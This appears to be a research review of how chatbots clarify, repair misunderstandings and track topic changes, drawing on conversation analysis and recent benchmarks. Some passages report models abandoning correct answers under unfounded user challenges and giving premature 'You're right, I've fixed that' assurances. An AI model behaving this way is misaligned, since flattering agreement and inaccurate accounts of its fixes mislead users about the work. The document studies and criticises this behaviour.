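- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty. They include clarifications and also overresponses, in which an assistant gives more than the user reasonably asked for and so covers several possibilities at once.
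- Addressing acts respond to a failure. A user may repair the misunderstanding, reformulate the request, or give up and restart in a new session.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the messages. The table compares how often each act occurred. Every row except the last gives a share of the named party's turns.

| Measure | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users repair | 18% | 3% |
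| Users reformulate | 5% | 4% |
| Users clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants overrespond | 45% | 5% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The main finding is that the models were three times less likely than people to clarify and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Both figures compare AI assistants with their own users, who have a different role in the conversation. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. So the threefold gap doesn't show that a human assistant would have asked more, although the tasks in the collections differ and WildChat users may have needed to be asked more questions. The sixteenfold gap is better evidence of a difference between AI and human assistants, because human assistants made follow-up requests at a rate much closer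 to that of their users.

The labels may also be unreliable. Three of the researchers checked them by hand on 108 messages and reached a kappa of 0.71 after discussing their disagreements and labelling again. Many of the early disagreements were about whether a message was a clarification or a follow-up, the two categories in the headline result, and the hand-labelled messages contained only seven clarifications. The difference in repairs is probably more reliable. The models also produced a great many acknowledgements, as "Good to know!" would suggest.

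Shaikh and colleagues also found that trouble tends to continue. In WildChat, the chance of an addressing act was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% on the user's next turn after one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Success continued too, as the chance of an advancing act in WildChat rose from 32% to 47% after an earlier one. Early trouble therefore predicts later trouble but may not cause it. Some requests are hard throughout, and some users complain more readily than others, so preventing the first failure might not prevent the second.

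They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a user's message alone what kind of act the user would perform next. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 tasks, from the opening requests that this model classified correctly and with the most confidence. A model tested on Rifts should ask for clarification when a user sends code with no instructions, follow up when a user wants a name for a blog, and do neither when the request is complete.

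The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 23%, when guessing would have given 33%. They were right on 96% of the complete requests but only 2% of the others. About 24% of the test tasks are complete requests, so a model that never asked anything would have scored about the same as the seven models' average.

Shaikh and colleagues tried to fix this by letting the forecaster decide when to add a fixed instruction to clarify or follow up. This raised Llama 3.1 8B to 54%, while no model exceeded 27% without this intervention. This result shows that a small model can ask when told to. It is weaker evidence that the forecaster can identify when asking is useful, because they chose the test tasks with a forecaster of the same kind, though trained on separate data.

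### Tests of newer models

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, an earlier paper from 2024 by Shaikh and other colleagues, found that models produced far fewer grounding acts than people and tended to write as if common ground already existed. The models in both this paper and the Rifts study are now old.

More recent models still seem to ask few clarifying questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The seven models it evaluated, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in fewer than 11% of these cases. Larger models were not clearly better. Training that rewards direct answers may partly explain why models ask so rarely.

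Their benchmark, VagueBench, avoids one weakness of Rifts because its designers know exactly what each request leaves out. They start with a complete request, such as one for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications, and cut it down to "Help me work on this article". A simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when the model asks about it. The test measures whether the model asks, how many details it recovers per question, and how well the final answer covers the original request. The simulated user will answer questions for up to ten turns, though many real people would lose patience sooner.

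Asking for information is not enough to establish shared understanding. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, pairs of AI agents negotiated over how to divide shared resources between their projects. A single agent could work out the best division, but pairs consistently failed to reach it, partly because they lost track of what had happened between them or stuck to early proposals. The amount of information they exchanged did not by itself explain the gap. The result may not carry over to conversations with users, but the assistant also stuck to an early proposal, its outline for the board.

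### When a provisional answer is enough

For the prompt "What causes tailbone pain?", Rifts gives a model credit only for asking a question, such as whether the user has fallen recently. But the user may prefer a short list of common causes, so a model that rarely asks questions isn't necessarily doing badly.

Clark and Brennan's work supports this objection. They describe a speaker who identified an abstract drawing as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with rising intonation. The speaker wasn't sure the description would work and was inviting the listener to suggest another. A draft can invite correction in the same way if it comes with a note such as "I've assumed this is for the board, so tell me if it isn't." The user can correct the assumption with one word, and seeing the draft may help her discover what she wants.

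Clarifying questions can also make users more likely to accept a faulty reply. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each reply. Everyone received one sound reply and two that each broke a requirement in their instructions. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones.

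They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For instance, someone who had just told the assistant who should install the lock might overlook an installation date that was too late. The replies that followed questions were also tailored to people's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the questions themselves. Still, it suggests that people assume a clarifying exchange has established more understanding than it has.

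A provisional answer works as grounding when the user can see what the assistant assumed, can tell whether it is wrong, and can correct it with little effort or expense. An answer to the tailbone question may fail the second condition, since someone in pain may not know which details matter. A restaurant booking fails the third if cancelling costs money. The assistant must also abandon its first guess once the user corrects it, and in the simulations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, models often relied too heavily on their early attempts. A test could give the assistant credit for stating its assumption in a draft, have the user correct that assumption, and check whether the next draft changes.

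## Checking how misunderstandings are noticed and repaired

In turn 10 of the budget conversation, the assistant gives the user a page written for the school board, with a table she had withdrawn. If she objects, the assistant has to work out which part of the conversation it got wrong. People often face the same problem with each other, and *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) describes how they deal with it.

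Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because many of their cases involved no mistake. For example, a speaker who stops to search for a name has said nothing wrong. People also let plain errors pass. In one recording, an Avon saleswoman recommends two perfumes, "which is the newest fragrances", and the customer says "uh huh". Something becomes a trouble source when a participant treats it as a problem, so you can't find repairs by looking for errors.

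### Who raises the problem and who fixes it

Every repair has an initiation, in which someone signals a problem, and a completion, in which someone solves it or gives up. Schegloff and colleagues call the person who produced the trouble source "self" and anyone else "other". Either can initiate or complete the repair, which gives four combinations.

| Who signals the problem | Who fixes it | Example |
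|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | A speaker says "this year", then "I mean this quarter" |
| Other | Self | Told that Al is here today, a listener asks "He is?", and the speaker says "Well he was" |
| Self | Other | A speaker can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan" |
| Other | Other | A speaker says "playing around", and the listener suggests "fooling around" |

Self-correction is by far the most common outcome. The "preference" for it describes how conversation is organised, not what speakers want. The speaker gets the first two chances to fix a problem, during the turn and just after it. The listener's chance comes in the next turn, but listeners often pause briefly first, which gives the speaker more time to make the correction. When listeners do step in, they usually just point to the trouble, even if they know the answer. For example, one speaker mentions "that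 waiter over there", his friend asks "Wait-er?", and he replies "Waitress, sorry."

Typed chat removes some of the chances to notice and repair a misunderstanding that speech provides. Users reword their messages before sending them, which the log doesn't show, and the assistant starts its reply without leaving a silence. The assistant's reply and the user's next message therefore matter more than the same two turns do in speech.

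### Three ways to signal a problem

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied how listeners signal trouble in twelve languages: Cha'palaa, Dutch, English, Icelandic, Italian, Lao, Mandarin, Murrinh-Patha, Russian, Siwu, Yélî Dnye and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of informal conversation between families and friends, they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Three formats made up 92% of cases on average:

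- An open request signals a problem without locating it, as in "Huh?"
- A restricted request asks about one part of what the speaker said, as in "Who?"
- A restricted offer proposes an understanding for the speaker to confirm, as in "She had a boy?"

People tended to use the most specific format they could. The estimated chance that a listener would choose an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions, 78% if there had been noise, and 76% if the listener was busy with something else. If an open request didn't fix the problem, the chance that the next attempt would also be open was only 17%. A specific question takes the listener more effort than "Huh?" but spares the speaker from repeating everything. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the turn they repaired.

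After turn 5 ("Actually, this is going to parents, not the board"), the assistant could have asked "Could you clarify?", "Which parents?" or "So I should drop the board's decisions?" The last is the most useful because the user can answer it in one word. An open request like "Could you clarify?" is also harder to justify from a model than from a person, since the model receives the exact text and can't mishear it. Yet Lachenmaier and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' questions were often generic and missed the source of trouble.

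The frequency of repair in spoken conversation probably doesn't carry over to chat. Speakers sometimes mishear each other, which doesn't happen in text, and people may also handle repair differently when they write. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users widely initiate repairs but often leave them uncompleted. So there is no good basis for expecting an assistant to raise a problem once every set number of messages.

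### Correcting a misreading after the reply

Sometimes a listener misunderstands without noticing and replies anyway. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, analyses how the original speaker can then correct the misunderstanding. The speaker's first turn is in first position, and the mistaken reply is in second. In third position, the speaker returns to the first turn and repairs it. The person who asked which ones were open and was told about shelters made this kind of repair by saying "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads."

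Schegloff finds four parts in such repairs. Few contain all four, but the parts nearly always come in this order:

1. An opening, usually "no", warns that a repair is coming.
2. An acceptance, such as "that's okay", responds to an apology or excuse. It appears almost only when the other person has heard a complaint that the speaker didn't intend.
3. A rejection sets aside the misreading, as in "I'm not criticizing."
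4. The repair itself usually begins with "I mean". The speaker contrasts the intended meaning with the misreading, rephrases it, makes it more specific or explains it.

In turn 11 of the budget conversation, the user might write, "No, I don't mean a page for the board. I mean one that parents will read." Turn 5 is the trouble source, turn 10 reveals the misreading, and turn 11 repairs it. "Third position" refers to this order, however many messages come in between. In one of Schegloff's cases, a caller to a radio show talks about teenagers who "rob", and it takes a page and a half of transcript before the host's reply shows that he is thinking of store robberies. The caller then explains that he meant vandalism at schools.

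The listener may also discover the misreading. In one call, a civil defence director phones a truck manager called Phil, reaches his son, also called Phil, and asks about sending out trucks. The boy says "Oh you want my daddy." This is called fourth-position repair, and an assistant can do the same whenever a later message makes no sense under its reading of an earlier one.

Schegloff calls third and fourth position the "last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity", or shared understanding. After them, conversation has no regular place for a misunderstanding to come up, so it surfaces only if someone returns to the subject. During the Vietnam War, a radio host and a caller argued about whether American troops were "there" for the United Nations. The caller meant Korea and the host meant Vietnam. Neither noticed, and by the end they were nearly shouting. They sorted it out only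 because the caller rang back with a page reference from an almanac. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* describes a rare case in which people dealt with the trouble after these positions had passed, so they are not always the last opportunity to do so.

This defence works only if the reply reveals the misreading and the speaker understands the reply well enough to see it. Both conditions can fail in chat. The reply "Good to know!" in turn 6 didn't reveal the misreading, so the user couldn't see it until the page arrived. A user who asked for a program and can't read code may not notice a misreading even after receiving it.

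### Four checks on a transcript

The analyst first checks whether the assistant raised the problem itself. This means looking for a question or a stated doubt in its reply to the trouble source, and noting how specific it is. Assistants in chat logs seldom ask for clarification, so in most cases the user will have started the repair.

The next step is to check whether the assistant named the right trouble source. If it responds to turn 11 with "Sorry, I'll make the wording clearer", it has treated style as the problem. "Sorry, you told me this was for parents and I wrote it for the board" correctly identifies the problem as the audience. But the user has just written "parents", so the assistant could be repeating her word. The evidence is stronger when her correction is vague, such as "That's not what I asked for", because the assistant then has to find the trouble source itself.

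The third check is whether the assistant reinterpreted the original turn or only apologised. A third-position repair is meant to give the other party another chance to respond to that turn. The analyst can compare the new page with the one the assistant should have written if it had understood turn 5 from the start. If the new page greets parents but still lists the decisions the board has to make, part of the misreading remains. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, call such remnants "old-hypothesis contamination". In their example, a user asks for help with a memo for a "review", the assistant assumes a board meeting, and the user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a rollout failed. The assistant adds the causes but still presents the failure as a learning moment.

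The final check is whether the correction lasted. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes a scenario in which a user with favism, which makes certain drugs dangerous, reminds the assistant that they can't take the drug it suggested. The assistant then proposes another drug with the same risk. The scenario is an illustration, not an experimental result, but it shows why you need to look beyond the item the user corrected. If the user in the budget conversation later asks for a covering email, that email should also be written for parents.

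### How five models responded to a challenge

Lachenmaier and colleagues used 2,511 solvable and 2,600 unsolvable maths problems to test whether models indicate that something is wrong, whether they identify it, and what they do when a user questions their answer. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges her crayons in 16 rows with minus six in each, and the task is to work out how many she has. The correct response to an unsolvable problem was that it had no answer.

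Each model's answer then received three follow-ups, each in a separate copy of the conversation. The first was "Are you sure?", the second asked whether the specific answer was correct, and the third was "Shouldn't it be 36?" The five models produced 25,555 initial answers and 76,665 replies to the follow-ups. The user's problem is turn 1, the initial answer is turn 2, the follow-up is turn 3, and the reply to it is turn 4. Ranges in the table cover the three follow-ups.

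| Model | Solvable problems right in turn 2 | Unsolvable problems right in turn 2 | Right answers to solvable problems kept in turn 4 | Wrong answers to unsolvable problems that mention the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99.2–99.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98.0–98.3% | 69.7% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97.0–99.7% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled 70B version) | 95% | 18% | 56.6–69.1% | 53.3% |
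| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63.1–92.2% | 47.4% |

All five models did well on solvable problems but missed more than half of the unsolvable ones. The last column shows that they often pointed out the flaw and gave a number anyway. For example, a model might note that a row can't hold minus six crayons and then multiply. Such an answer passes the second check but doesn't help the user much, so it's worth recording separately whether an assistant mentions a problem and whether it acts on it. The differences between models in the last column are rough because the program that labelled the answers was only 75% accurate.

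What happened to wrong answers varied even more:

- GPT-4o kept 72–73% of its wrong answers to solvable problems and 73–77% of those to unsolvable ones. Phi-4 kept 75–82% and 77–92%. Both corrected only about 5–10%, whichever follow-up they got.
- Claude corrected 12–24% of its wrong answers to solvable problems and replaced another 20–29% with new wrong ones. It had made only about 50 such errors, so the first range amounts to roughly 6 to 12 answers. On unsolvable problems, where it had made about 1,500 errors, it corrected 34–46% after the first two follow-ups but 13% after "Shouldn't it be 36?"
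- DeepSeek corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems and 45–52% of those to unsolvable ones.
- Mistral corrected 62% of its wrong answers to solvable problems when the follow-up named its answer. After "Shouldn't it be 36?", it gave a new wrong answer 79% of the time.

Models also sometimes changed to a wrong response after correctly saying that a problem had no answer. GPT-4o did this in 10–14% of cases. Phi-4 did so in about 3% after the first two follow-ups and 23% after the third, while DeepSeek's rate rose from 12% to 27% to 31%.

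The suggested answer was 36 for every problem. Lachenmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the true answers, whose median was 24, vary widely. The suggestion must often have been absurd, and a plausible wrong answer tailored to each problem might have misled the models more often. Even so, Claude answered 36 in 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable cases, whereas the suggestion had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Claude, Phi-4 and DeepSeek all gave the suggested answer much more often when the problem had no right answer.

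An appendix reports that average accuracy on solvable problems at turn 4 was 37% for DeepSeek and 40% for Mistral. These figures don't fit the rates above, because a model that got 95% right and kept at least 56.6% of those answers should score at least 53%. The rates for keeping and changing answers are therefore safer to use. The study has no human comparison, and all five models are now old.

### Whether "Are you sure?" is third-position repair

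Lachenmaier and colleagues describe all three follow-ups as third-position repair initiations, but they don't fit Schegloff's use of the term. In third-position repair, a speaker repairs her own earlier turn after seeing that the other party misread it. "Are you sure?" questions the assistant's answer, so the assistant's turn is the trouble source and the user is the "other" who initiates repair. That makes the follow-up an ordinary next-turn initiation, nearly as open as "Huh?" Schegloff and colleagues note that people regularly hear such initiations as leading up to a disagreement. "Shouldn't it be 36?" also offers a correction, in the cautious question form that people often use to correct each other.

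In the unsolvable problems, the user has not said what she meant, so the model has no intended meaning to take up. This is so even if the trouble is in her first message and a model prompted to reread it might find the flaw. And when the model's answer is right, there may be no trouble at all.

The experiment is therefore good evidence of how models respond to a challenge, but weak evidence of how they respond to a correction such as "No, I mean parents." A test of third-position repair needs a simulated user who has a specific meaning in mind and states it after the model misses it.

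### Whether users have to do the repairing

Early work on third-position repair found that models handled it poorly. *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) collected examples in a dataset called Repair-QA and found that exposure to it significantly improved GPT-3 models' performance. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) extended the task to models that work with images, which had to use a correction to mark the right place in a picture. The models in both papers are far behind current ones, but the improvement in GPT-3 models suggests that the difficulty was at least partly due to a lack of training.

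Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue in *Performance without understanding* that a chatbot can take part in a conversation without understanding it, because it generates text that fits and relies on the user's feedback to correct misunderstandings. People keep alternative readings of a remark available and can return to them, whereas a chatbot, in their view, just generates a new response from a longer text.

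Pütz and Esposito's main example is a conversation with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The user wrote "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke", and the chatbot offered sympathy about the violin. They then tried different corrections. When the user said that the bottle had broken and not the violin, the chatbot apologised and described the event correctly. When the user said only that "the other thing" had broken and left pieces of glass, it apologised again but wrote that someone had dropped a bottle. It had used the new detail but had not gone back to the original message, in which the violin was dropped. When the user only mentioned broken glass, it switched from the violin to the bottle without acknowledging any mistake.

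In another conversation, the chatbot said that 9791 was not a prime number. When the user asked "Are you sure?", it correctly said that the number was prime. When the user asked again, it went back to its first answer. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot's successful repairs are "only accidentally correct" and depend on how the user words the correction.

They had only a few examples, which they chose to illustrate a theory. They also qualify the conclusion in their notes, where they report that the chatbot later returned to the right answer about 9791 and kept to it, and that in further trials there were topics on which they could not talk it into wrong answers. In another note, they argue that a chatbot strictly can't do third-position repair because every turn is a fresh start. This seems to me a weak account of what a chatbot can do, since the text it starts from contains the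 user's original message word for word.

In later evidence, users still notice most misunderstandings, but the other part of the argument has less support. All five models in the maths experiment gave wrong responses to most of the unsolvable problems, and GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely corrected an error even when the user questioned it.

The claim that chatbots succeed only by accident now looks too strong. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, includes cases in which an assistant gets its work back with instructions for fixing it, including the missing field, the format and the need to tie the field's value to a source. Assistants succeeded in 91 of 99 cases of one kind and 109 of 126 of another, which is unlikely to be luck. However, the feedback had already identified the problem, and *OptionWorld* distinguishes this from deciding alone when to restart unfinished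 work. GPT-4o's record on solvable problems also counts against the idea that chatbots simply take whatever direction the user's wording suggests, although DeepSeek and Mistral fit that description better.

Pütz and Esposito's point about returning to an earlier reading also has some support. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in different orders. When the clarification came first, Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks and Flash in 55.4%. When the clarification came after an ambiguous request, the rates fell to 42.8% and 45.7%. Contamination was about twice as high in coding as in writing, perhaps because an early assumption about a program affects its whole structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results. Lin and colleagues concede that order effects can partly reflect a bias towards recent information.

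They could reduce the contamination by explicitly cancelling the earlier interpretation, and in a small controlled test they eliminated it by having the model resolve the uncertainty before it answered. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) instead has a separate controller handle the repair. So the way developers build assistants may explain the user's large share of the work better than a permanent limit on what models can do.

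### Why stubbornness and overreadiness to agree both defeat repair

At the rates in the maths experiment, DeepSeek would answer about 950 of 1,000 solvable problems correctly. If you asked "Are you sure?" after every answer, it would correct 31 to 35 of its roughly 50 wrong answers but change about 412 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4o would start with about 970 right answers. Asked the same question, it would correct two or three of its roughly 30 wrong answers and change between five and eight right answers to wrong ones.

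A changed answer from DeepSeek is poor evidence that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4o keeps nearly all its right answers, but asking it is a poor way to get an error fixed. Repair is useful only if the assistant responds differently when there is a problem, and neither model does this enough.

The same applies to what a user wants. A stubborn assistant keeps writing for the board after turn 11. An overready one gives way even when there is nothing to correct, so if the user asks "Are you sure parents need the glossary?" to find out why it's there, the assistant apologises and deletes it without explaining. Ready agreement can also end a repair too soon. An assistant that says "You're right, I've fixed that" gives the user a reason to stop checking, even if the board's decisions are still on the page.

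A test of repair therefore needs both corrections that the assistant should accept and unfounded challenges that it should resist. An assistant could get full marks on a test with only corrections by always giving way, and on a test with only unfounded challenges by never changing its answer.

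## Checking how changes of topic and task are handled

In turn 9 of the budget conversation, the user writes "OK, back to the summary." She is returning to an earlier task, not correcting anything, and the assistant has to work out how things stood when she left it. Whenever a conversation moves on, the listener has to decide whether the old matter is finished, suspended or dropped, and which of its details still apply. An assistant will never write a suspended summary that it treats as finished, and it will put back a dropped table that it treats as suspended.

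### How people change topic

Sometimes two people agree that a topic is over before either of them starts another. *Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973) describes an exchange that can close any topic, in which one person says "Okay?" and the other says "Alright". A piece of conventional wisdom can also close a topic. In one phone call from the paper, Theresa says that things always work out for the best, Dorrinne replies "Oh certainly", and a few words later they say goodbye. In either case, the other person can always decline to close the topic by saying more about it.

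If someone then says only "Well" or "OK", they pass up their turn and give the other person a chance to bring up something new. If neither does, the conversation starts to close. People can also ask for a topic without proposing one, with questions such as "What's new?" *Generating topic* (Button and Casey, 1984) calls these topic initial elicitors. An assistant's "Is there anything else I can help with?" is similar, but it implies that the last matter is finished, and the user may not think so.

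Many topics don't end so clearly. In what Schegloff and Sacks call topic shading, a speaker says something related to the last remark but with a different focus, and nobody makes a point of ending the old topic. In one of their recordings, Ken mentions that Al likes sailing. Roger says Al doesn't any more, because the boat is gone, and that he now likes driving fast Austin Healeys. Al says "not any more" to that too, because the engine blew up, and soon they are discussing $350 worth of repairs. Each remark follows from the one before, and no single turn marks the change from boats to engines.

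Sacks considered this stepwise movement a general feature of ordinary conversation. In *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters*, Jefferson (1984) studied a case in which it is especially useful. Someone who has just heard about a friend's trouble can't decently start on an unrelated subject, but the two can move to one gradually.

Stepwise movement makes topics hard to code. In *The organization of sequences as a source of coherence in talk-in-interaction*, Schegloff warns that it can be hard to say what the topic is even in a single sentence. Incomplete actions are often easier to follow. The request for a budget summary remains open until the assistant delivers the page, whatever else it and the user discuss in the meantime.

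Jefferson calls talk that interrupts an activity without ending it a side sequence. Afterwards, people may name the activity they are returning to or just carry on with it. Speakers also use certain words to show how a turn relates to what came before. Schegloff and Sacks call "by the way" a misplacement marker, because speakers use it to show that the next remark shouldn't be interpreted by its position. For example, a woman calling a radio show asks what something costs, gets an answer and says thank you, then adds, "OH BY THE WAY", that she likes the new programming. Without the marker, the host might have looked for a connection with the price.

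Other markers, such as "anyway", are less specific. Park (2010), in *Marking an Impasse*, treats "anyway" as a device for closing a sequence, but people also use it to return to an earlier point. Searching a log for "anyway" will therefore find places where something changed, but you still have to read the next few turns to see what happened to the previous topic or task.

### The digression in the budget conversation

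In turn 7, the user withdraws her request for the table and then asks what "fund balance" means. Her question opens a side sequence. The table is now dropped, but the summary is only suspended, because she has asked for it and the assistant hasn't written it yet. Both changes happen in a single message, with only "Also" between the withdrawal and the question.

The assistant answers the question in turn 8. In turn 9, the user accepts the answer with "Thanks", closes the digression with "OK", and names the task she is returning to with "back to the summary". She marks the return about as clearly as possible, which rules out, for example, reading "Please write it" as a request to write up the definition. The assistant returns to the summary in turn 10, so it has correctly identified the suspended task.

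But the assistant returns to an old version of the summary. The phrase "back to the summary" identifies the task but doesn't list its requirements, and the page in turn 10 fits the request as it stood in turn 4. An assistant can therefore recognise a clearly marked return to an earlier task and still get it wrong.

But the glossary carries over too much from the digression. The user's question gave the assistant some reason to write "savings" on the page, or to explain "fund balance" in a few words where it appears, but not to add six definitions.

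Suppose instead that she hadn't clearly returned to the summary for parents. After turn 8, she might have asked whether the district's fund balance was low, why it had fallen, whether the board could have used it to keep the music teachers, and then how to raise this at Thursday's meeting. Each question follows from the last answer. By the end she probably wants help with what to say to the board, but she hasn't said whether she still wants the summary, and even a careful reader couldn't tell from the transcript. The assistant would have to ask, and "Do you still want the summary for parents as well?" would be enough.

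### A benchmark built backwards from the final task

The most detailed test of how models handle such changes is the one by Tack and colleagues, the source of the restaurant example. They describe what the user wants at turn t as an intent state:

I_t = (f_t, C_t, C_t^rev, y_t)

Here f_t is the task, C_t is the set of details that define it, C_t^rev is the part of that set the user has revealed so far, and y_t is the correct answer. This gives exact definitions of the three kinds of change in the restaurant example:

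- A reveal ("I am vegan") leaves the task and its details the same (f_t = f_{t−1} and C_t = C_{t−1}), but C_t^rev grows.
- A revision (New York becomes Brooklyn) keeps the task and the number of revealed details, but gives at least one of them a new value (c_{i,t} ≠ c_{i,t−1} for some i).
- A switch (from finding a restaurant to booking it) changes the task (f_t ≠ f_{t−1}), but the two tasks share some details (C_{t−1} ∩ C_t ≠ ∅).

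Conversations that change direction are hard to score because someone has to decide what the right final answer is. Tack and colleagues avoid this by taking a problem that already has a checkable answer, making it the user's final request, and inventing a conversation that leads up to it.

One of their problems is to name an ancient village. The village belongs to a National Historic Landmark that dates back to A.D. 1350, has a trail of 1,100–1,500 feet and lies 34–36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. GPT 5.1 first separates the task (name the village) from the three details. To create a revision, it invents a wrong value for one detail, such as A.D. 1400, which the user gives first and corrects later. To create a switch, it invents an earlier task that shares some of the details, such as finding the trail's length. A scheduling program then orders everything so that, for example, the wrong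 date comes before its correction and the user reveals all of a task's details before leaving it. Since the conversation always ends with the original problem, the original marking method still works.

The problems came from four existing tests: 200 school maths problems (GSM8K), 100 questions to turn into database queries (BIRD-SQL), 100 hard search questions (BrowseComp+) and 50 software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified). In the main experiment, each conversation had two reveals, two revisions and two switches across up to seven user turns.

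### Why switches usually hurt most

All nine models did worse on maths, database and search problems when the request changed during the conversation. Their scores fell by 16–23% in maths, 4–30% on database questions and 6–71% in search, relative to their scores on complete requests. To find out which changes caused the drop, Tack and colleagues also gave two of the models conversations with only one type of change. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with GPT 5.1 first and GPT 5.5 second.

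| Type of problem | Complete request | Two reveals | Two revisions | Two switches | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 98.0 / 99.0 | 97.0 / 96.0 | 96.5 / 97.0 | 87.0 / 87.5 | 82.0 / 80.5 |
| Database | 72.0 / 80.0 | 72.0 / 76.0 | 72.0 / 77.0 | 59.0 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 71.0 |
| Search | 49.0 / 65.0 | 45.0 / 46.0 | 47.0 / 61.0 | 45.0 / 62.0 | 34.0 / 57.0 |
| Software | 72.0 / 86.0 | 50.0 / 80.0 | 62.0 / 90.0 | 0.0 / 82.0 | 0.0 / 80.0 |

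In maths and database work, switches clearly hurt most, lowering both models' scores by 11 to 15 points, while reveals and revisions lowered them by at most four. The search and software results don't support Tack and colleagues' claim that switches are consistently the hardest type of change. In search, GPT 5.5 lost 19 points to reveals and only three to switches. Its software scores barely differ between the three types, given that there were 50 problems and each is worth two points. Adding more kinds of change doesn't always lower scores, since both models did better on database questions with all six changes than with two switches alone.

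The zeros in the software row need a different explanation. Most agents could make at most 100 tool calls per turn, where a tool call is an action such as searching a file or running a test. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit. Fewer than 4 in 100 calls were used to run or edit code, and the rest were used to look around. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also fell to zero in the main experiment. When an agent scores zero because it ran out of calls, the score doesn't show whether it knew which task it was supposed to be doing. The switches do seem to have set off GPT 5.1's searching, as it still solved at least half of the problems without them. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200 calls, so DeepSeek's unchanged software score of 76% can't be fairly compared with the other agents' scores.

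A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that switches make models lose track of what the user wants. At the end of each turn in the maths conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and another model judged the answer.

| Type of change | Correct with one change | Correct with two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99% | 98% |
| Revision | 98% | 96% |
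| Switch | 89% | 82% |

So part of the trouble arises before the model starts on the arithmetic. Tack and colleagues suggest that a switch requires a bigger update because the model has to disregard more of what it has read. This seems plausible, but the experiment covered only one kind of task and one model, which is no longer current.

In the maths conversations with six changes, four models did worse when the user revealed or revised something after the last switch than when the switch came last. The two groups of problems were about equally hard when stated in full. The models could often handle the new task at first, but had difficulty combining details from before and after the switch. In the restaurant case, an assistant might correctly book in Brooklyn when the woman asks for a table, but drop that location when she adds that her aunt is coming too. When you read a transcript, it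 is therefore worth checking the second and third replies after a switch, even if the first one is right.

Tack and colleagues also tested whether conversation length or too little reasoning could explain the errors. GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of maths problems in four-turn conversations with one change of each type. It solved 87.5% when they added three turns that changed nothing, but 82.0% when those three turns contained further changes, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. More reasoning before each reply didn't improve the model's maths score, which was 82.0% with it and 83.0% without.

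Training did help. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, improved from 64% to 76% on evolving maths conversations after fewer than 50 training steps on conversations of this kind, and it still solved about 95% of complete requests. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from a lack of practice, although the training and the test both used maths problems. (Restating the user's current request at every turn also recovers some of the loss.)

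### What announced switches leave out

Users in this benchmark announce what they are doing. They begin a switch with a phrase such as "Now let's think about this", a reveal with "Wait, I forgot to mention" and a revision with "Wait, I need to correct that". For the search questions, a language model reworded the messages to sound more natural, but most of the results come from messages with the fixed phrases. Real users may give less warning, and users in the stepwise version of the budget conversation would give none.

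The benchmark also only partly covers what happens to the old matter. The intent state holds one task at a time, so the old task disappears from it when the user switches. Users must also specify each task fully before leaving it, so none of them breaks off halfway and comes back, as the user does with her question about fund balance. To represent that, the state would need a list of open tasks, with each task's requirements and whether it is suspended. A single message also can't contain two changes, like the withdrawal and the question in turn 7.

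The study by Tack and colleagues is also limited in what it can show about details that should not carry over, because they rejected any invented earlier task whose extra details changed a reference model's answer to the final problem. They had good reason to, since the final answer might otherwise no longer have been correct. But this left mostly harmless distractions from earlier tasks, whereas the assistant in the budget conversation could spoil the page by carrying over the wrong detail. Leftovers from the same task can also do harm. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues cover requirements that the user withdraws within one task, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found that even a change the user proposes and then rejects can derail the work.

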